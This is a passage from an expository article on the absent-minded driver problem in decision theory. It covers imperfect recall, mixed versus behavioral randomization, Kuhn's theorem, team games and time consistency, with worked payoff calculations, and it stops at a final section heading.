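# Randomized strategies under imperfect recall and the absent-minded driver problem

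## The driver's problem and the terms it needs

The absent-minded driver problem is a puzzle in decision theory about a driver who has to act at two places on a road but cannot tell which one he is at. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in the 1990s, and game theorists and computer scientists soon replied. It is a problem of planning under *imperfect recall*, which means that the agent at some point lacks information he once had, such as an earlier observation or his own earlier move. The driver does best if he leaves his choice partly to chance, which a lone decision maker ordinarily has no reason to do. The best plan he can make before setting out also seems, by an ordinary calculation, to be a mistake once he is on the road, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

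In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, he must take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which gives a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, with a payoff of 1. At an intersection, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, or remember whether he has already passed one. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that readers who doubt anyone could lose track of two exits imagine the 17th exit instead. The driver knows while planning in the bar that he will be unable to tell the intersections apart, and he cannot use outside aids to keep count, such as moving a coin from one pocket to the other.

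The payoffs are utilities, which means they represent the driver's preferences over gambles among the outcomes. With these payoffs, he is indifferent between spending the night at the motel for sure and taking a gamble with a 1/4 chance of getting home and a 3/4 chance of ending up in the disastrous area.

### Trees, information sets and recall

Game theorists draw a problem like this as a decision tree, which starts from a single point, branches wherever the decision maker or chance has a move, and ends in outcomes with payoffs. At the first intersection, the driver can exit for a payoff of 0 or continue to the second, where exiting gives 4 and continuing gives 1.

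A tree of this kind shows what can happen, but not what the driver knows at each point. Game theorists represent that knowledge with *information sets*, which are groups of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent must therefore follow the same rule of behaviour at every point in a set. The driver's two intersections form one information set. The same actions must be available at both, since otherwise he could work out his location from the actions available.

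An agent can be unable to tell two points apart without having forgotten anything. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a modified penalty kick. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first pick. She can shoot to a side only if both picks agree on it. The goalkeeper has to jump without having seen her picks. He has only imperfect information, because he never knew what she picked. The shooter has imperfect recall, because she knew her first pick and then forgot it.

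Piccione and Rubinstein define the agent's *experience* at a decision point as the sequence of information sets he has come through and actions he has taken, ending with the set he is in now. He has perfect recall if his experience is the same at any two points in the same information set. The driver has only one information set, d. His experience is (d) at the first intersection and (d, continue, d) at the second. These differ although both intersections are in d, so he has imperfect recall.

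The driver's imperfect recall takes an unusual form. The shooter knows at her second pick that it is her second, but the driver does not know which intersection he is at. This is *absentmindedness*, the kind of imperfect recall in which two decision points on the same path lie in one information set, so the agent cannot tell whether he has been there before. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, describe it as forgetting whether one took some action at all, and not just which action it was. Tewolde and colleagues measure its degree by the largest number of points in one information set that a single path can pass through. The degree is 2 for the driver and 3 in their own version of the problem, which adds a third intersection.

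Most of this vocabulary goes back to Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*. Kuhn described perfect recall as a condition in which the rules allow each player to "remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices". His trees allowed players who forget, but not absentminded ones. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) point out in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* that Kuhn required that no two moves in an information set lie on the same play, or path through the tree. The driver's tree violates this requirement. Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately left it out, and some of their critics thought that this omission caused the difficulties.

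### A forgetful person, or a team with one instruction

The driver's confusion need not come from memory loss, though that is the obvious way to read the story. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that a driver might have a perfect picture of every intersection in his mind and still fail to infer that he is at the 17th.

Battigalli and Generoso object that the standard model doesn't separate the information a player receives from what he remembers. An information set represents what a player knows at a given moment, but not whether any gap in that knowledge comes from the rules of the game or from the player's own memory. They propose describing the two separately. This shows that identical intersections are not enough to produce the driver's problem, because a driver with a good memory could count them. The problem arises when he retains only the latest thing he saw and has no idea how much came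 before it.

In 1957, John Isbell had instead interpreted the decision maker as an organization of many agents who all want the same thing and act on different occasions. No agent need forget anything, but the organization can still have imperfect recall, either because it must keep its instructions simple or because its agents cannot communicate. In the highway problem, for example, a haulage firm might station one employee at each intersection to direct its truck, give both the same written instruction, and tell neither which intersection is his. A strategy is then just the text of the instruction. Tewolde and colleagues add a newer example, a program that runs as several copies, where one copy lacks information that another has just received.

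The two readings share a tree but suggest different answers about who controls which choice. An employee at one intersection plainly does not choose for a colleague at the other, but it is much less clear whether the forgetful man chooses for his later self. Even for teams, the model leaves open whether one member can give orders to another. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, observe that an inability to pass on information does not imply an inability to pass on orders. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to send the order to fire.

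### Strategies and the best plan

A *pure strategy* is a rule that fixes one action for each information set. The driver has one information set and two actions, so his only pure strategies are always exit, worth 0, and always continue, worth 1. Neither can get him home, because he would have to continue at one intersection and exit at the next, and a pure strategy makes him take the same action at both.

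The driver could toss a coin in the bar and decide to always continue if it lands heads and always exit if it lands tails. This is a *mixed strategy*, a single random draw before the start that selects a pure strategy for the whole problem. He gets 1 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 1/2. Mixing doesn't help him, because no weighting of the two pure strategies can average more than the better of them.

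He could also take the coin with him and toss it at each intersection. This is a *behavioral strategy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions at each information set, with an independent draw at every visit. He can then continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, even though he follows the same rule at both. With a fair coin this happens one time in four, and the plan has an expected payoff of 1.25, which is more than he gets by going to the motel for certain.

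For the general case let p be the *continue probability*, the probability of driving on at an intersection. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and ends at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is therefore

0 · (1 − p) + 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The payoff there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, its maximum.

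| Continue probability p | Disastrous area (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always exit) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 (fair coin) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 2/3 (best plan) | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 (always continue) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Continuing with probability p = 2/3 is the best plan, even though it gets him home slightly less often than a fair coin does, 2/9 of the time against 1/4. The fair coin puts him in the disastrous area half the time, and the higher continue probability takes him there less often and to the motel more often. Any p strictly between 1/3 and 1 beats always continuing, so he can gain from randomizing even if p is not exactly 2/3. Decision theorists call the plan with p = 2/3 *planning-optimal*, or ex ante optimal, meaning best when judged before the drive begins. Isbell had already shown that only absentmindedness can give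 a lone decision maker a strict gain from randomizing.

The gain from randomizing depends on the payoffs. Let H be the value of home and M the value of the motel, with the first exit still worth 0. The expected payoff is then Hp − (H − M)p². If home is worth more than twice the motel, this is greatest at p = H / (2(H − M)), which is less than 1, so the driver should randomize. Otherwise he should continue every time. With H = 4 and M = 1, home is worth four times the motel, so he should randomize.

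### The puzzle without randomizing

The puzzle arises even for a driver who cannot randomize. His best plan is then to continue at every intersection, for a sure payoff of 1. When he reaches an intersection, he cannot tell which one it is. The plan takes him through each intersection exactly once, so it seems reasonable to give each a probability of 1/2. If he continues, he ends up at the motel and gets 1 in either case. If he exits, he gets 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2, so exiting now looks twice as good as the plan he made before setting out.

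People usually abandon a sensible plan because their tastes have changed or because they have learned something about the world that they did not know when they planned. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that neither reason applies to the driver. He wants exactly what he wanted in the bar, and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. Two principles that normally agree conflict in his case. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless his information or preferences change. The second is that a person should at every moment do whatever has the highest expected payoff, given what he believes at that moment.

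Following the second principle does not settle the matter either. The figure of 2 assumes that if he is at the second intersection, he drove past the first. But if this reasoning leads him to exit, it would have led him to exit at the first intersection too. He must therefore be at the first intersection, where exiting is the worst thing he can do, so he should continue. If he continues at intersections, however, the probability of 1/2 applies again, and so does the argument for exiting.

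Under the plan of always continuing, exiting looks worth H/2 and driving on looks worth M, so the driver is tempted to exit exactly when home is worth more than twice the motel. Randomizing improves the plan under the same condition, but the lack of randomization does not fully explain the conflict. Piccione and Rubinstein found that the conflict returns when he plans with p = 2/3 and gives some probability to having passed the first intersection.

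*Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper in 1997 with a set of replies that disagreed about what had gone wrong, or whether anything had. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, called the example provocative and worth having, but held that a careful analysis leaves no paradox and no inconsistency. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, returned to something like Kuhn's old restriction, arguing that one can and should formulate decision problems so that no information set contains two decision points on one path. Piccione and Rubinstein noted that several of the replies arrived at p = 2/3 as the consistent rule at the intersection, but from different assumptions about what the driver can control and when he may think again. They were not persuaded that any one set of assumptions was right. They also insisted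 that the version without a coin shows the paradox "in full strength". They argued that being rational means choosing well from the alternatives one has, which may not include a random device.

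## Randomizing once at the start and randomizing at every turn

The driver gains from a coin only if he tosses it at each intersection, which is a behavioral strategy. Tossing it once in the bar and following the result all night is a mixed strategy, and it does no better than using no coin. Most of game theory can ignore this difference, because a player who forgets nothing can produce the same probabilities of outcomes with either kind of strategy. When players forget, each kind can produce some probabilities that the other cannot.

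### Two gaps between the strategies

The lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* show this with two small trees. In one, a player chooses Left or Right, forgets what she chose, and chooses Left or Right again. With a mixed strategy, she can choose Left twice or Right twice, each with probability 1/2. No behavioral strategy does this, because her second choice would have to depend on the first, which she has forgotten. Let a be the probability that she chooses Left the first time and b the probability that she chooses Left the second time. To rule out Left followed by Right, she needs a(1 − b) = 0, so either a = 0 or b = 1. If a = 0, she never chooses Left twice, and if b = 1, she never chooses Right twice.

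The other tree is the driver's decision tree without the payoffs. A player moves twice in the same information set and picks Left or Right with equal probability each time, so she sometimes picks Left and then Right. A mixed strategy never produces that sequence, because every pure strategy here picks the same action both times.

A mixed strategy can fail to reproduce a behavioral one only if the player is absentminded, meaning that some path enters the same information set more than once. Otherwise, the notes construct an equivalent mixed strategy by giving each pure strategy a probability equal to the product of the behavioral probabilities of its actions. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin at each of two separate information sets can instead draw one of her four pure strategies at the start, each with probability 1/4. She reaches each set at most once, so she can toss both coins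 in advance and use each result if she reaches the corresponding set.

The driver would open the same envelope twice. For his best plan, the recipe puts a weight of 2/3 on always continuing and 1/3 on always exiting. This amounts to tossing a biased coin once, in the bar, and it gives a different result from tossing the same coin at each intersection:

| Use of a coin that lands on "continue" with probability 2/3 | Disastrous area (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
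|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss in the bar | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A toss at each intersection | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

The driver ends up in the disastrous area equally often under both methods. The extra toss at the second intersection shifts a probability of 2/9 from the motel to home, where he gets 3 more, which adds 2/3 to his expected payoff. No other coin tossed at the bar would match that payoff, since no mixed strategy earns him more than the 1 he gets by always continuing.

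### Kuhn's theorem and where it needs memory

Kuhn's 1953 paper established when a player can replace a mixed strategy with a behavioral one. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, state that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioral strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if they give the same probability of reaching every point in the tree, whatever the other players do. Most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient. Kuhn also proved that it is necessary if there are at least two actions at every decision point. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) illustrates the need for perfect recall with a tree that has four outcomes, where a player without perfect recall cannot use a behavioral strategy to give two of them a probability of 1/2 each.

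Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to players who are unaware of some possible moves, but they keep the structure of the textbook proof. The proof starts with a mixed strategy, which assigns weights to pure strategies, and constructs a behavioral strategy from it. At each decision point, it uses only the pure strategies whose earlier actions allow the player to get there. The behavioral strategy's probability for an action is the total weight of those strategies that choose the action, divided by the total weight of all of them. If none of them has any weight, the choice of probabilities doesn't matter.

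The probability that the player's own actions take her along a path is the product of these shares. The numerator of each share is the weight of the pure strategies that allow her to reach a decision point and then take the action on the path. These are exactly the strategies that allow her to reach her next decision point, so each numerator cancels the next denominator. This leaves the total weight of the pure strategies that allow the whole path, which is the probability under the original mixed strategy.

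The proof relies on perfect recall when it assigns one probability to a whole information set. The shares were calculated for a single decision point, and without perfect recall they could differ at another point in the same set. With perfect recall, the player has passed through the same information sets and taken the same actions on the way to every point in the set, so the same pure strategies allow her to reach each one and the shares are the same.

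Suppose, for example, that a player with a good memory wants to choose Left twice half the time and Right twice the other half. Under the construction, she chooses Left first with probability 1/2, then repeats her first choice with certainty. If she forgets that choice, the calculation still gives Left a probability of 1 after Left and 0 after Right, but these two points now lie in the same information set and must have the same probability. The driver has the same difficulty if he tosses a fair coin in the bar to decide between always exiting and always continuing. His calculated probability of continuing is 1/2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, because he reaches the second only if he has chosen to always continue.

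### Why repeated visits reward a fresh draw

Kuhn's theorem is about which outcomes a player can bring about, not whether randomizing is worthwhile. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) sets out a standard argument that randomizing is never worthwhile for someone who maximizes expected utility, because an average of the options' values cannot exceed the largest of them. This extends the point about the toss in the bar to every choice. Icard quotes a 1987 remark by Robert Aumann, later one of Piccione and Rubinstein's critics, who found it difficult to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin".

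The argument is correct for mixed strategies but fails for the driver's behavioral strategy, because that strategy is not an average of always exiting and always continuing. Isbell showed in 1957 that this difference is due to absentmindedness, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove his result as their Proposition 1.

Take any behavioral strategy in a problem without absentmindedness, and look at one information set. No path passes through it more than once, so the probability of an action there can appear only once in the probability of any outcome. If b(a) is the probability of action a at that set, the expected payoff has the form

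Σ b(a) · g(a) + g.

Here g(a) is the contribution of the paths on which the agent takes action a at that set, leaving out the factor b(a), and g is the contribution of the paths that miss the set. Neither depends on the probabilities he uses there, so the payoff is linear in them, and he loses nothing by always taking the action with the largest g(a). He can repeat this for each of the other information sets in turn, recalculating g and g(a) each time. His payoff never falls, so he ends with a pure strategy at least as good as the one he started with.

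This reasoning covers agents who forget a great deal, as long as they are never absentminded. If the driver could tell the intersections apart, he could continue with probability p at the first and q at the second. His expected payoff would be

4p(1 − q) + pq = 4p − 3pq.

This is linear in p for fixed q and in q for fixed p. The best choice is p = 1 and q = 0, which takes him home every time for a payoff of 4. The absentminded driver has to set q equal to p. The term 3pq then becomes 3p², so the payoff is a curve in p rather than a straight line, and its highest point can lie between 0 and 1.

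Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse. In any tree with absentmindedness, some path takes two different actions at the same information set. Suppose that the payoff is 1 at the end of this path and 0 everywhere else. No pure strategy reaches the 1, but a behavioral strategy that gives every action positive probability sometimes does. So in every such tree, randomizing helps for some payoffs, but not for all. For example, the absent-minded driver should continue every time if home is worth less than twice as much as the motel.

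The payoffs in that proof describe a driver who cares about only one exit. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) gives the smallest case, a player who moves twice in one information set and wins 1 only if she takes a particular action first and the other action second. If she chooses the first of these actions with probability x at each move, her expected payoff is x(1 − x). This is 0 for both pure strategies and highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. In the three-intersection version from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, the driver gets 6 at the third exit and nothing anywhere else. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is 6p²(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 8/9.

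The same method applies to Piccione and Rubinstein's suggestion of a 17th intersection. If only the 17th exit has any value, the driver must continue 16 times in a row and then exit, which happens with probability p¹⁶(1 − p). The slope of this expression is zero where 16(1 − p) = p, so the best continue probability is 16/17.

| Only exit with a reward | Best continue probability | Chance of taking that exit |
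|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1/2 | 25% |
| 3rd | 2/3 | 14.8% |
| 17th | 16/17 | 2.2% |

With p = 16/17, he exits too early about 62% of the time and drives past the 17th exit about 36% of the time. Randomizing works much less well than memory, since a driver who could count the exits would succeed every time. But the absent-minded driver has no chance of succeeding without randomizing.

Randomizing at every turn can also help when the stakes are ordinary, though the gain may be small. Icard describes a motorist who will face 35 stop signs and can't remember his past actions. Each time he drives through one, he has a 0.1 chance of getting a ticket that costs 20, for an expected loss of 2. Stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K in wear on the car, so each extra stop costs more than the one before. With a good memory, he would stop 32 times and drive through 3 times, at an expected cost of about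 27.1. Without one, his only pure strategies are to stop every time, which costs about 28.1, and never to stop, which costs 70. If he instead drives through each sign with probability 0.1, the expected cost falls to about 27.4, which recovers most of what he loses by forgetting.

Icard gives another example, in which the agent has only a little memory. It has to guess whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time, and it has only two internal states, one for each guess. The best deterministic rule starts with the guess of 99% and switches permanently to 90% when a tail appears. Since a tail eventually appears with either coin, this rule is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses and hardly better than chance after 500. The best random rule also switches when it sees a tail, but each later head gives it about a 3% chance of switching back. It is right at least 77% of the time at any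 point after the first few dozen tosses. No mixture of deterministic two-state rules can match this, because after 500 tosses they are all close to chance. The agent returns to the same internal state repeatedly, much as the driver keeps arriving at what seems to be the same intersection, and randomizing each time lets it act differently on different visits.

### When one draw at the start is better

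The absent-minded driver has no opponent. In games with an opponent, a player can also randomize to avoid being predictable, and randomizing separately at every turn can be worse for this purpose than randomizing once at the start.

Suppose two teammates who cannot communicate each pick Left or Right while an opponent guesses a side. The team scores 1 if their picks match and the opponent guessed the other side, and 0 otherwise. If the teammates toss one coin beforehand and both follow it, they always match and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, which guarantees them an expected score of 1/2.

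Suppose the teammates have to toss separate coins, and let a and b be their probabilities of picking Left. The team scores ab if the opponent guesses Right, and (1 − a)(1 − b) if the opponent guesses Left. The product of these two scores is a(1 − a) · b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16 because neither a(1 − a) nor b(1 − b) can exceed 1/4. The smaller score is therefore at most 1/4, and the team can guarantee 1/4 by using fair coins. With fair coins, the teammates make different choices half the time, and the opponent guesses correctly in half of the remaining cases.

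This example has no equilibrium in behavioral strategies if one treats the team as a single player. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. If the opponent guesses Left with probability g, the team can score g by always picking Right or 1 − g by always picking Left. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so the team must score at least 1/2 in any equilibrium. But if the team uses separate coins, the opponent can always hold it to 1/4 or less, so no equilibrium exists. With a shared coin, there is an equilibrium in which the opponent guesses each side half the time and the team scores 1/2.

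The forgetful penalty kick in *Imperfect-Recall Games* works in the same way, with the shooter's two picks replacing the teammates'. Isbell and Kuhn showed in the 1950s that equilibria in behavioral strategies can fail to exist, and Philipp Wichardt published a simple example in 2008. John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium uses mixed strategies. Kuhn's theorem extends the result to behavioral strategies in games with perfect recall, but not in games with imperfect recall. *Imperfect-Recall Games* adds that deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium in behavioral strategies is computationally hard.

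This is consistent with Isbell's result because the team is not absentminded. Each teammate picks once and knows which of the two he is. Bošanský, Čermák and colleagues (2016) prove in *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* that a player without absentmindedness always has a pure best reply to any fixed strategy of an opponent. Here, always picking Left or always picking Right is such a reply. The team randomizes only because the opponent would exploit a predictable choice, whereas the absentminded driver would gain from randomizing even if everyone knew what he was going to do.

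Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on who counts as a player. The argument above lets the team change both picks at once. If each teammate is instead a separate player who takes the other's strategy as given, it is an equilibrium for all three people to toss fair coins. A teammate who switches to always picking Left still scores 1/4, because the other teammate picks Left half the time and the opponent guesses Right half the time. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) describes such teams as able to agree on their strategies but not to synchronize their actions. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the solution for these teams in 1997. The team chooses the independent strategies that guarantee it the highest expected score, and these form part of an equilibrium among the individual players.

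Separate draws do worse as the team grows. With k teammates who must all pick the same side, a shared coin still guarantees 1/2, but separate coins guarantee only 1/2ᵏ, which is less than one in a thousand for ten teammates. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) cites a formula by Leonard Schulman and Vijay Vazirani for how large the loss from uncorrelated play can be. If the team can get V with correlated play and each of the k members has m options, the loss can reach (1 − V)(1 − m¹⁻ᵏ). For two teammates with two options and V = 1/2, this is 1/4, which matches the drop from 1/2 with a shared coin to 1/4 with separate coins.

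A player can also combine the two methods by drawing a behavioral strategy at random before the start. Isbell, and later Steve Alpern, proved that equilibria in such combined strategies exist in a class of games with imperfect recall. The combination doesn't help the driver, because if he draws his continue probability p at random in the bar, his expected payoff is an average of values of 4p − 3p², none of which is above 4/3.

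### What each kind of randomizing takes for granted

To carry out a mixed strategy, a player has to remember the result of the draw or have some other way of coordinating her actions. In the penalty kick, if she remembers before her second pick that the coin told her to go left both times, she also knows her first pick, which she is supposed to have forgotten. Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016), in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, make the same point about Wichardt's example, where the draw lets a later action depend on a forgotten one. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, conclude that behavioral strategies are the natural choice when recall is imperfect, because players may be unable to carry out mixed-strategy equilibria even though these exist. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares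 Hierarchies* (2025) prefers behavioral strategies for the same reason and traces the argument back to Kuhn.

This objection is good when the player is one forgetful person, but weaker when the player is a team. Two teammates who meet beforehand can toss a coin together and each write down the result, even if they cannot communicate later. The haulage firm with an employee at each intersection could do the same by tossing a coin at headquarters and printing the result in both sets of instructions. Whether a mixed strategy is available therefore depends on what the tree represents, and cannot be determined from the tree alone.

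Behavioral strategies require some memory too, since the driver has to remember the number 2/3. Information sets do not show whether a player knows which strategy she is using. Joseph Halpern, one of those who replied to Piccione and Rubinstein, proposed a model that represents this knowledge separately. The driver's story assumes that he remembers his plan and forgets only where he is. On that assumption, he could also remember the result of a toss in the bar, so he could use a mixed strategy, but it would gain him nothing.

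The driver needs a source of randomness that he can use again at each intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein build this into their definition of a behavioral strategy. Without absentmindedness, an agent following such a strategy draws once on reaching an information set. An absentminded agent may reach the same set again, so Piccione and Rubinstein have to specify that the random device operates independently on every visit.

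Some methods that look random don't meet this requirement. Suppose the driver continues if the last digit on his own number plate is even. Even if he doesn't know the digit until he looks, it is the same at both intersections, so this is a mixed strategy. Two copies of a program that start from the same random seed have the same problem. A device that reversed its result each time he used it would do better than independent tosses. If it started at random, half the time he would continue and then exit, for an expected payoff of 2. But such a device carries information from one intersection to the next, and he isn't allowed to use outside aids to keep count.

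The driver can easily get independent draws with roughly the right odds. With an ordinary die, he continues with probability exactly 2/3 if he does so on the numbers one to four. With only a fair coin, he can toss it twice at each intersection and exit only if both tosses land tails. His continue probability is then 3/4 and his expected payoff 1.3125, close to the maximum of 4/3. Icard observes that different tasks require different properties of a random source, and that a coin or the second hand of a clock will do for some of them. The teammates need a source that their opponent cannot predict, but the driver has no opponent, so it is enough that his results at the two intersections are independent.

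Even so, the driver may have no random device. In their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein say that the usual model leaves open what a decision maker can decide, when he decides it, whether he can change his mind, and whether he can use random devices. They call the availability of random elements "not at all obvious". Giving the driver a coin therefore changes the problem by adding to his alternatives.

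## The view that the plan and the choice at the intersection conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein see the driver's puzzle as a conflict between two rules: keeping to the best plan unless information or tastes change, and maximizing expected payoff at every moment. They call the first rule a "quite minimal" principle, since it only spares the driver from rechecking what he has already worked out correctly. But if he rechecks the plan at the intersection anyway, he finds that it no longer maximizes his expected payoff.

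Game theorists use the term *time consistency* to describe the usual agreement between the two rules. A strategy is time consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches by following it, he would not prefer a different strategy for the rest of the decision problem, given his beliefs there. With perfect recall, the time consistent strategies are exactly the optimal ones. If a change would help at some point the agent might reach, he could have improved the original plan by including it.

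### Resetting the plan on the road

The conflict is simplest when the driver cannot randomize, but it remains when he can. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. Over many drives, he reaches the first intersection every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so three in five arrivals are at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore have him assign probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection. They also consider another way of forming beliefs, which changes the numbers but does not remove the conflict.

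Now let him choose a new continue probability p, to apply both here and at any later intersection. If he is at the first intersection, the whole drive is ahead of him and he expects 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing, so he expects 4 − 3p. Weighting the two by his beliefs gives

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Keeping the plan is worth 1.6. Exiting outright is also worth 1.6, so he would not prefer it to the plan.

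| Continue probability p | Expected payoff judged in the bar | Expected payoff judged at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right-hand column assumes that the driver has followed p = 2/3 up to now. He is more inclined to exit because the calculation counts the second intersection twice, once as a place he may still reach and once as the place where he may already be. The best p is 2/3 for the whole drive and 0 for the second intersection alone, and the calculation on the road averages the two cases, so it gives a value in between.

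If he assigns some other probability α to being at the first intersection, the best new value of p is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 where that is negative. This equals 2/3 only when α = 1, so he keeps the original plan only if he is certain that he is at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein consider that certainty unreasonable, because his plan takes him past the first exit with probability 2/3.

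They also describe a problem in which the conflict appears even though randomizing doesn't help the agent. He chooses left or right twice without being able to tell the two choices apart, then makes a third choice that he can recognize. Going left all three times pays 1, going left, right and right pays 3, and everything else pays 0. He can get the 3 only by randomizing over the first two choices, but that produces left and then right at most a quarter of the time, so it is worth at most 3/4 on average. The best plan is therefore to always go left. But when he faces one of the first two choices under that plan, he thinks it is equally likely to be either. Going right from then on would pay 3 if this is the second choice and 0 if it is the first, for an average of 1.5, against 1 for keeping the plan.

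### The one plan that survives a second look

Is there any continue probability that the driver would not want to change? Suppose his plan is to continue with probability q. He then gives the first intersection a probability of 1/(1 + q), and putting this into the formula above gives a best new value of

p = 2/3 − q/2.

With q = 2/3, he wants 1/3. But if he supposes that he has been following 1/3 all along, his probability of being at the first intersection rises to 3/4, and he wants 1/2. From 1/2 he moves to 5/12. Each correction is half the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so the values converge to 4/9, where p and q are equal. The coin at least lets the driver's reasoning settle, since without it he would keep switching between exiting and continuing.

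Continuing with probability 4/9 is the only time consistent strategy, but it is a poor plan. Its expected payoff, calculated in the bar, is 4(4/9) − 3(4/9)² = 32/27, or about 1.19. This is less than the 4/3 from the optimal strategy, which is therefore not time consistent, and less even than the 1.25 from tossing a fair coin. It also takes the driver to the disastrous area with probability 5/9.

Piccione and Rubinstein write that committing to the best plan made in advance is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", so they do not recommend 4/9. They still find the example paradoxical, because a driver who keeps the commitment has to disregard a calculation that looks correct. They also call the definition of time consistency a very strong criterion. It assumes that a driver who reconsiders at an intersection can bind himself for the rest of the drive, which they concede is naive if he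 knows he may reconsider again. If the test lets him change only his choice at the current intersection, the plan of 2/3 passes. Aumann and colleagues defend this version, which they call action-optimality.

### The conflict without absentmindedness

The plan and the choice can also conflict for an agent who always knows whether she has been somewhere before. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2, a fair coin toss puts a player on the left or the right, and she sees which. She can stop for a payoff of 2, or go on to a second choice, where she has to name her side but has forgotten it. On the left, her payoff is 3 if she names it correctly and −6 if she doesn't. On the right, her payoff is 4 if she is correct and −2 if she isn't.

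She cannot tell the sides apart at the second choice, so she must decide in advance which side to name. Her best plan is to stop if she is on the left, go on if she is on the right, and name right. This gives her 2 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 3. But if the coin puts her on the left, going on and naming left would give her 3, while stopping gives her only 2, so she would want to change both her present choice and the later one. No plan is time consistent here, because whichever side she plans to name, she will want to name the other side if she finds herself on it.

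Example 2 is less puzzling than the driver's case in one respect. Since making her plan, the player has learned which side she is on, so the rule against revising a plan without new information does not forbid her to reconsider. The driver has learned nothing comparable, because he already knew he would be at an intersection. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* describes his new evaluation as a response to a change in circumstances that he had expected, and concludes that the danger of his abandoning the plan is "only apparent".

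Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, objects to the verdict on Example 2. He questions how the player on the left can plan to name left later, since she will then have no sign that she departed from the original plan. She will assume that she followed it, conclude that she is on the right and name right. This is even clearer if two people with the same interests make the two choices. The one who sees the coin has no reason to go on from the left, since her partner would take going on as a signal that the coin came up right. Battigalli therefore proposes a weaker test, in which an agent who reconsiders must expect to follow the original plan at every later information set that the plan could have reached. Every optimal plan passes this test, but so do some inferior plans.

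In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein accept the weaker test for teams whose members cannot communicate well, but doubt that it suits every forgetful individual. Someone may forget the details of a long report and still remember what she decided to do about it. In Example 2, though, a player who can remember "name left" could equally remember that she is on the left. She would then go on from both sides and average 3.5 instead of 3. Battigalli would say that this is a different decision problem and needs a different tree, while Piccione and Rubinstein would say that the tree as drawn doesn't specify whether she can remember which side she is on. Both positions imply that the information sets alone don't specify what the player can carry forward, so someone has to specify it separately.

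A strategy can also be time consistent without being optimal, again without absentmindedness. The following example has the form of Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 6, with illustrative payoffs. A coin toss decides whether a woman enters a red room or a blue room first. In each room she can stop or go on, and in the second room she no longer knows that she has been in the first. Her payoff is 3 if she stops in the first room she enters, 0 if she stops in the second, and 2 if she goes on both times. The best plan is to stop whether the room is red or blue, which guarantees her 3.

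Suppose, however, that her plan is to go on in both rooms. In the red room, she thinks it equally likely to be her first or her second. Stopping would then pay 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, so she prefers to go on and collect 2. Going on now but stopping in the blue room would be worse than either. The same reasoning applies in the blue room, so the plan is time consistent even though it pays 1 less than planning to stop. Planning to go on gives her an even chance of already being in the second room, where stopping pays 0, whereas if she had planned to stop, she would know in either room that it was her first.

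### When plan and choice must agree

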